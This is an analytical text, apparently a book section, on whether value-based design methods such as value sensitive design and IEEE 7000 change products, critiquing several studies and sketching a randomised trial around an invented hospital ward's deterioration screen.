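Self-report is still the best evidence on some questions. Only Fiona can say whether she understood what she was agreeing to, and researchers could not tell from a usage log that a relative was too intimidated to ask for a doctor. Researchers can learn more by asking people what they want, building it and then observing its use. On the invented ward, the hospital could ask relatives whether they would use a review button, install one, and record how often they pressed it and how many of the patients they pressed it for needed treatment.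 If hardly anyone pressed the button, staff would have to ask relatives whether they had no concerns, had not noticed it or were afraid of annoying the nurses.

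## Do the design methods work?

The hospital can test a review button by installing it and seeing what happens. The design method that led to the button is harder to test, because nobody knows what the same team would have built without that method. There is fairly good evidence that value-based methods get designers to write down more values and possible harms than conventional planning does. There is much less evidence that the finished products differ, and hardly any that the people affected are better off.

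### Four kinds of success

An evaluation of a design method can measure four different things.

| What it measures | Question | Example from the invented ward |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Do designers find the method useful? | The team rates the workshop 6 out of 7 |
| Ideas | Do they think of more or better values and harms? | The team lists patients' sleep and what relatives know |
| Product | Does the product change? | The screen gets a review button it would otherwise have lacked |
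| Outcome | Are people better off? | More deteriorating patients get treatment in time |

Success on one row doesn't guarantee success on the next. A team can enjoy a workshop that produces nothing new, list patients' sleep as a concern without changing the alert threshold, or add a button that nobody presses. A method that designers dislike could also produce a safer screen, just as some safeguards worked even though users rated them poorly.

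### How researchers have used value sensitive design

Few papers on value sensitive design carry out the method in full, which matters when judging whether it works. For *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) searched four academic libraries and the method's own website for work published from 1996 to 2016, and could read 219 papers. Only 17 of these, about 8%, developed a technology using all three of the method's investigations: conceptual, empirical and technical. Another 96 discussed particular values, contributed techniques or proposed extensions, and the remaining 106 applied none of the three investigations.

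| What the 17 projects reported | Projects |
|---|---|
| Technical measures to address the values | 17 |
| Empirical methods in enough detail to repeat | 11 |
| Possible harms and benefits | 9 |
| Possible value tensions | 7 |
| Demographic data on the stakeholders who took part | 7 |
| Moving back and forth between investigations | 4 |
| A specific or repeatable way of identifying stakeholders | 3 |
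| A structured way of resolving value tensions | 1 |

Moving back and forth is supposed to be central to value sensitive design, so four of 17 projects is a poor result, though some teams may have done it and not mentioned it in a short conference paper. The low figure for identifying stakeholders is more worrying, because a team that overlooks a group will probably overlook that group's values too.

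All 17 projects proposed technical measures, but in 11 the researchers mainly matched known features to values, such as encryption to security, and relied mostly on their own knowledge. A competent engineer might have added encryption anyway, in which case the method justified the feature but did not change the product. Seven projects also went straight from conceptual work to technical design and consulted stakeholders afterwards, when changes are usually harder to make.

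The review counts what researchers reported doing and doesn't assess whether their products were better than others. It also leaves out anything companies built but didn't publish about, and its coverage ends before today's chatbots appeared. Winkler and Spiekermann call for more examples of good practice that researchers have evaluated for long-term effects.

### Designers' opinions of a new toolkit

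Designers often respond well to tools for thinking about values. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 24 cards about values that a design should promote or protect, and about related harms. The toolkit also includes a library of eight things AI can do (such as forecasting) and a blank grid for placing product ideas between two values.

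Thirty designers watched video demonstrations of the toolkit's first version and rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7. They rated their likelihood of adopting it lower, at 5.57. Most did not want to leave their usual design software to use a separate website. Twenty-one also questioned the sliders for scoring a concept on each value, and one asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. The researchers removed the sliders and moved the toolkit to FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use. The survey was useful for improving the toolkit, although participants rated it without having used it.

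Twelve designers then spent about 45 minutes using the new version to sketch an AI product for students or city residents. One planned an AI that would suggest breaks when it detected stress. The "autonomy" card led this designer to realise that the system was taking a choice away from the student, and the designer restructured the idea. Another had given each resident a personalised neighbourhood feed, then added a shared one so that neighbours would see some of the same things. Eleven of the 12 specified particular features only after using the cards.

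These changes to ideas are better evidence than a high rating. But designers often revise a sketch within 45 minutes, and no comparison group worked without the cards. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues argue that their toolkit supports early thinking about values better than Google's guidebook for AI products or Microsoft's guidelines for human-AI interaction, both of which they consider more useful later in design. They did not assign other designers to use those resources, so their argument rests only on what each resource contains.

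They also report that designers who encountered a card about harm in the first ten minutes made more major revisions than those who encountered one later, averaging 3.26 against 1.84. This could be because thinking about harm early changes how people define the problem, as the researchers believe, or because people who start earlier have more time left for revisions. However, if each designer made a whole number of revisions, no group drawn from 12 people could have an average that rounds to 3.26 or 1.84, so the researchers must have counted in some other way or made an error.

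### Ethical theories against a product roadmap

*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) compared a value-based method with a conventional product roadmap, a plan of future features based on expected technology, competitors and users' needs. The value-based method used the utilitarian, virtue and duty questions from Value-based Engineering.

The participants were 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve worked on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear, and 35 on a telemedicine service, mostly in pairs. They all made a roadmap first and then, some weeks later and after six hours of teaching on ethical theory, did an ethical analysis of the same product. The researchers sorted more than 2,000 ideas into categories. They counted an idea only for the roadmap if a student repeated it in the ethical analysis.

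| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Ethical theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Kinds of value, such as technical or social | 2.1 | 4.3 |

None of the roadmaps identified a possible harm. When students used the ethical theories, they worried about exhausted couriers, for example, and about children losing their creativity through constant play with a digital toy. Technical matters such as security and ease of use made up 62% of the value ideas in the roadmaps, compared with 5% in the ethical analyses.

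However, students had to list harms for the utilitarian question, whereas the roadmap's questions were about technology, the market and users. Much of the difference may therefore come from asking what could go wrong, which a team could do without studying philosophy.

A change between the two semesters supports this suspicion. In the second semester, students listed the product's stakeholders before making their roadmaps. Those roadmaps mentioned an average of 3.9 stakeholder groups, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for the two products in the first semester. In *Bridging ethics and technology design*, a doctoral thesis on the same students, Bednar (2023) suggests that the new instruction may have caused the increase, and that listing stakeholders could help whatever method a team uses. But the product and the use of teams also changed, so the comparison is not conclusive.

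The ethical analysis also involved more work, with three exercises to the roadmap's one. Its 17.8 ideas average 5.9 per exercise, only slightly more than the roadmap's 5.4. The utilitarian exercise produced 9.3 new ideas, virtue ethics 5.9 and duty ethics 2.5. Counting only new ideas put the later exercises at a disadvantage, but by then students had also had weeks to think about the product, which may have helped. Since everyone made the roadmap first, the study cannot separate the benefit of ethical theory from the benefit of thinking about the product again.

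### What the theories found and missed

The three theories also produced different kinds of ideas, though partly because of how the researchers worded the questions. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* reports that 44 of the 47 virtues students named came from the virtue question, which is to be expected because that question asked for virtues and vices. The question is still useful if designers would not otherwise think about character, and students raised some uncommon concerns, such as whether a child with a constant digital companion would become less brave without it.

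Duty ethics produced the largest share of values that people consider good in themselves, including freedom and equality, but also a lot of repetition. For each product, at least half of the students or teams named privacy in the utilitarian analysis, and at least half named it again under duty ethics. Open questions therefore do not prevent people from giving the familiar answers that critics associate with lists of principles.

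A list of principles might even have helped the students. The study compared their ideas with 11 themes from 84 published sets of AI principles. The students' combined ideas covered every theme for every product, except that nobody raised environmental sustainability for the telemedicine service or transparency for the teddy bear, a toy that might contain a microphone and camera. A quick check against the list of themes would have caught both omissions. A company with one team would probably miss more themes, because the study pooled the ideas of everyone who analysed a product.

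Environmental values made up only 1.1% of the value ideas from the ethical analyses. The researchers could not tell whether the theories or their own instructions caused this. A team using this method should probably add an explicit question about the environment.

Working designers may find it easier to recognise harms than to describe what a value would look like in a product. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 designers to choose one value and design a future AI tool for designers around it, with help from generative AI. They were more attuned to possible harms and mismatches than to positive accounts of the value. The study was exploratory and had no comparison group, but it fits the view that the opening question matters, since these designers began with a value and noticed harms, while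 students who began with features listed none.

That study also raises a problem for teams that use a chatbot to think about values. The chatbot's built-in assumptions, such as a preference for efficiency, could pass unnoticed into the product. The researchers who made the card toolkit left AI out of it for a similar reason.

### Do the ideas affect decisions?

A longer list of harms is useful only if someone acts on it, so Bednar asked the students whether they would invest in their product. Around 90% of those working on the courier app or the teddy bear said yes after making a roadmap, but only 50% to 60% did after all three ethical analyses.

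The telemedicine teams hardly changed their minds about investing, even though 16 of the 18 identified harms in all three ethical analyses. Thirteen teams would invest after the roadmap. The number who would invest in the original design was still 13 after the utilitarian and virtue analyses, and fell to 11 after the duty ethics analysis.

The teams' explanations show that people can complete an ethical analysis and then disregard it. Some teams weighed benefits against harms, but others mentioned only the benefits, or ignored the analysis and wrote about the product's potential to transform health care. One team's virtue analysis listed 11 harms, including damage to patients' trust in doctors, and eight benefits. The team then chose to invest without explaining why the harms were acceptable. Bednar suggests that a live presentation by the start-up's chief executive may have influenced the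 teams.

In a follow-up with 31 people, 21 would invest in the courier app after reading a roadmap, but only 10 after analysing it with one of the ethical theories. When they imagined that the company had made all the improvements they suggested, about nine in ten would invest. This suggests that the analysis led people to ask for a better product rather than just reject the idea. But nobody built the improvements, and the participants did not have to pay for them.

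The study also had no comparison group that spent the same time reconsidering the app without an ethical theory. A fall in investment is not necessarily good, either. If the telemedicine service would have helped more patients than it harmed, persuading people to reject it would have been a mistake.

### The same software, built twice

The obvious way to test whether a method changes products is to have different teams build the same product with different methods. Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, wrote that nobody had done this, although researchers had proposed more than 18 frameworks for building values into technology. Winkler blames the cost and the difficulty of controlling for differences in skill, motivation and commitment. The two 2026 studies do not fill this gap because their participants sketched ideas rather than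 building software.

Researchers have relied on case studies to judge whether the design methods work. In one case, a telemedicine start-up using such methods left patients' insurance status off the doctor's screen. Case studies cannot show whether a team working without these methods would have done the same.

Ecological interface design has better evidence, because researchers have tested its displays against conventional ones. But these experiments usually compare individual displays, and a display's success can depend on who designed it. One team's two anaesthesia displays had different results although both followed the same general approach.

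Winkler compared requirements to avoid having to build whole products. In an online experiment, 293 people imagined that only one navigation app existed and wrote down what its developers should never forget. Winkler randomly assigned them to think in terms of goals, needs, user requirements or one of two definitions of values, one from value sensitive design and the other from the IEEE 7000 standard behind Value-based Engineering.

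Two coders, who did not know which group had written each statement, turned the statements into 89 requirements. Another 162 people rated samples of these for their effect on individuals, society, the economy, the environment and the app's own long-term usefulness. Winkler treated these ratings as a measure of "ethical potential".

The choice of words made almost no difference to that measure. The only significant result was that requirements from the group using value sensitive design's definition scored slightly lower on economic effects than those from the user-requirements group (5.61 against 5.75 out of 7). Values had a few small effects on other measures, such as how unusual the requirements were. With about sixteen comparisons, some of these differences could easily be due to chance. Winkler also reports identical test statistics for economic effects and technical maturity, which were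 rated separately, so one is probably a copying error.

The experiment is evidence against a minimal version of these methods, in which a team only replaces the word "goals" with "values". It is not strong evidence against the full methods, because participants spent an average of 4.9 minutes on the task, with no ethical questions, interviews or discussion of who might be harmed. Winkler draws much the same conclusion.

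### Students, scorers and inventors

Most participants in the controlled studies were students. Those in Bednar and Spiekermann's study had more than 2,000 hours of training in business and technology, so they knew something about products. But they received course credit and later sat an exam on both planning methods, which gave them a reason to fill in every part of the form. Employees may have less reason to be thorough, since listing many harms could annoy a manager who wants to launch on time.

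Scoring may also have been biased in the roadmap study. Winkler's coders did not know which group had produced a statement. In the roadmap study, students described harms, virtues and personal maxims in the ethical exercises, so coders would often have been able to tell from the wording which exercise an idea came from. Coders who expect the ethical method to do well may then count ideas as values more readily. This is unlikely to explain the large gap in the number of harms, but it might explain smaller differences in the types of value.

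It is also hard to define a good ethical idea. Bednar and Spiekermann scored originality by how few people had an idea. Each value scores 1 minus the share of participants working on the same product who mentioned it, and a person's score is the average across all their values. Ethical analysis doubled the average score from 0.30 to 0.60, but the score does not measure importance. Health is essential to a telemedicine service, yet it would score only roughly 0.39 because about 61% of the telemedicine teams named it in their utilitarian analysis. A virtue such as gratefulness, which fewer than 10% of participants mentioned, scores above 0.9. The researchers acknowledge that some definitions of creativity also require an idea to be useful, which they did not measure.

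Winkler's ratings do address effects on people and the environment, but they come mainly from business and law students who judged each requirement separately. Harm often depends on how requirements combine and on details they leave out. A requirement to show the arrival time may look harmless until it is combined with one to share the user's location. Winkler notes that an IEEE 7000 example about detecting contraband does not specify how much metal should trigger the system.

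Finally, the people who evaluate a method are often those who developed it. Spiekermann, who helped write IEEE 7000, co-wrote both the roadmap study and the review of value sensitive design, and supervised Bednar's and Winkler's theses. Bednar says the student research influenced the development of the standard. The card toolkit's creators also evaluated it, and the lead researcher conducted and analysed the interviews. This doesn't make the results false, and Winkler published findings that gave little support to either definition of values. But inventors usually want their method to succeed, which can influence the many small decisions they make about instructions, categories and comparisons. Independent researchers should repeat the main studies.

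According to Winkler, IEEE 7000 states that it cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral abilities and choices of those who use it. This caveat is reasonable, but it makes the standard difficult to refute, because supporters can attribute a good product to the method and a bad one to the team. Only a comparison across many teams can separate the method's effect from the team's.

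### A fair trial

A small experiment could test whether people need the three ethical theories to identify serious harms. Researchers would randomly assign students to analyse the same product, for the same amount of time, using either the theories or a roadmap that also asks, "Who could this harm, and how?" If the roadmap group found as many serious harms, companies could skip training in the theories.

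A full trial would test products. Suppose several hospitals want a screen like the one on the invented ward. Every team would receive the same brief, risk model, budget and access to nurses and patients. The organisers would randomly assign the teams to four groups:

- usual practice, including usability testing;
- usual practice plus the question about harm;
- value sensitive design;
- Value-based Engineering.

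Teams in all four groups would need equal training time and the same AI tools, since researchers could otherwise mistake a chatbot's assumptions for the effects of a method. Coding agents have made working prototypes much cheaper to build since Winkler wrote about the cost of building software in parallel. The results would include any team that decided not to build the screen, because Value-based Engineering allows for that conclusion.

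The number of teams matters more than the number of people who rate their work. A thousand nurses comparing two screens could show precisely which one they preferred, but not whether the method or the team was the reason. The trial would need about 17 teams in each group, or 68 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two methods. It would need about 64 teams in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference half that size.

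Nurses, patients and relatives who had not worked with any team would then judge the screens, after the organisers had removed documents and labels that revealed the design method. The organisers would give these raters specific situations rather than ask for an "ethics score". In one, a daughter thinks her father is getting worse although his row on the screen is unmarked. Raters would try to get help for him, then say which of two screens they would want on his ward and why. The organisers should keep results for patients and nurses separate, so that neither group outvotes the other. To measure overreliance and underreliance, they would also have nurses work through simulated cases containing wrong scores.

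After a safety review, the hospitals might randomly choose three screens from each group and install each on three wards, making 36 wards in all. Any screen that failed the review would count against its method. Researchers would follow the wards for perhaps a year, recording how many deteriorating patients got treatment in time, how many false alerts staff answered, how often patients lost sleep, and what happened after relatives asked for a review. They would need direct access to these records because, according to Winkler, IEEE 7000 lets the responsible managers approve what information a project shares, and a manager might not want to share a bad result.

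Even a trial of this size would have limited power. If each ward had 1,000 patients in the year and 50 of them deteriorated, each method would have 450 deteriorating patients. The researchers could easily miss a difference of less than about eight percentage points in the share treated in time. They could miss even larger differences if screens within the same group varied a lot.

The researchers should publish their list of outcomes before the trial starts. They should report each outcome separately rather than combine them into one number, because one method might lead to screens that find more patients and another to screens that let more patients sleep.
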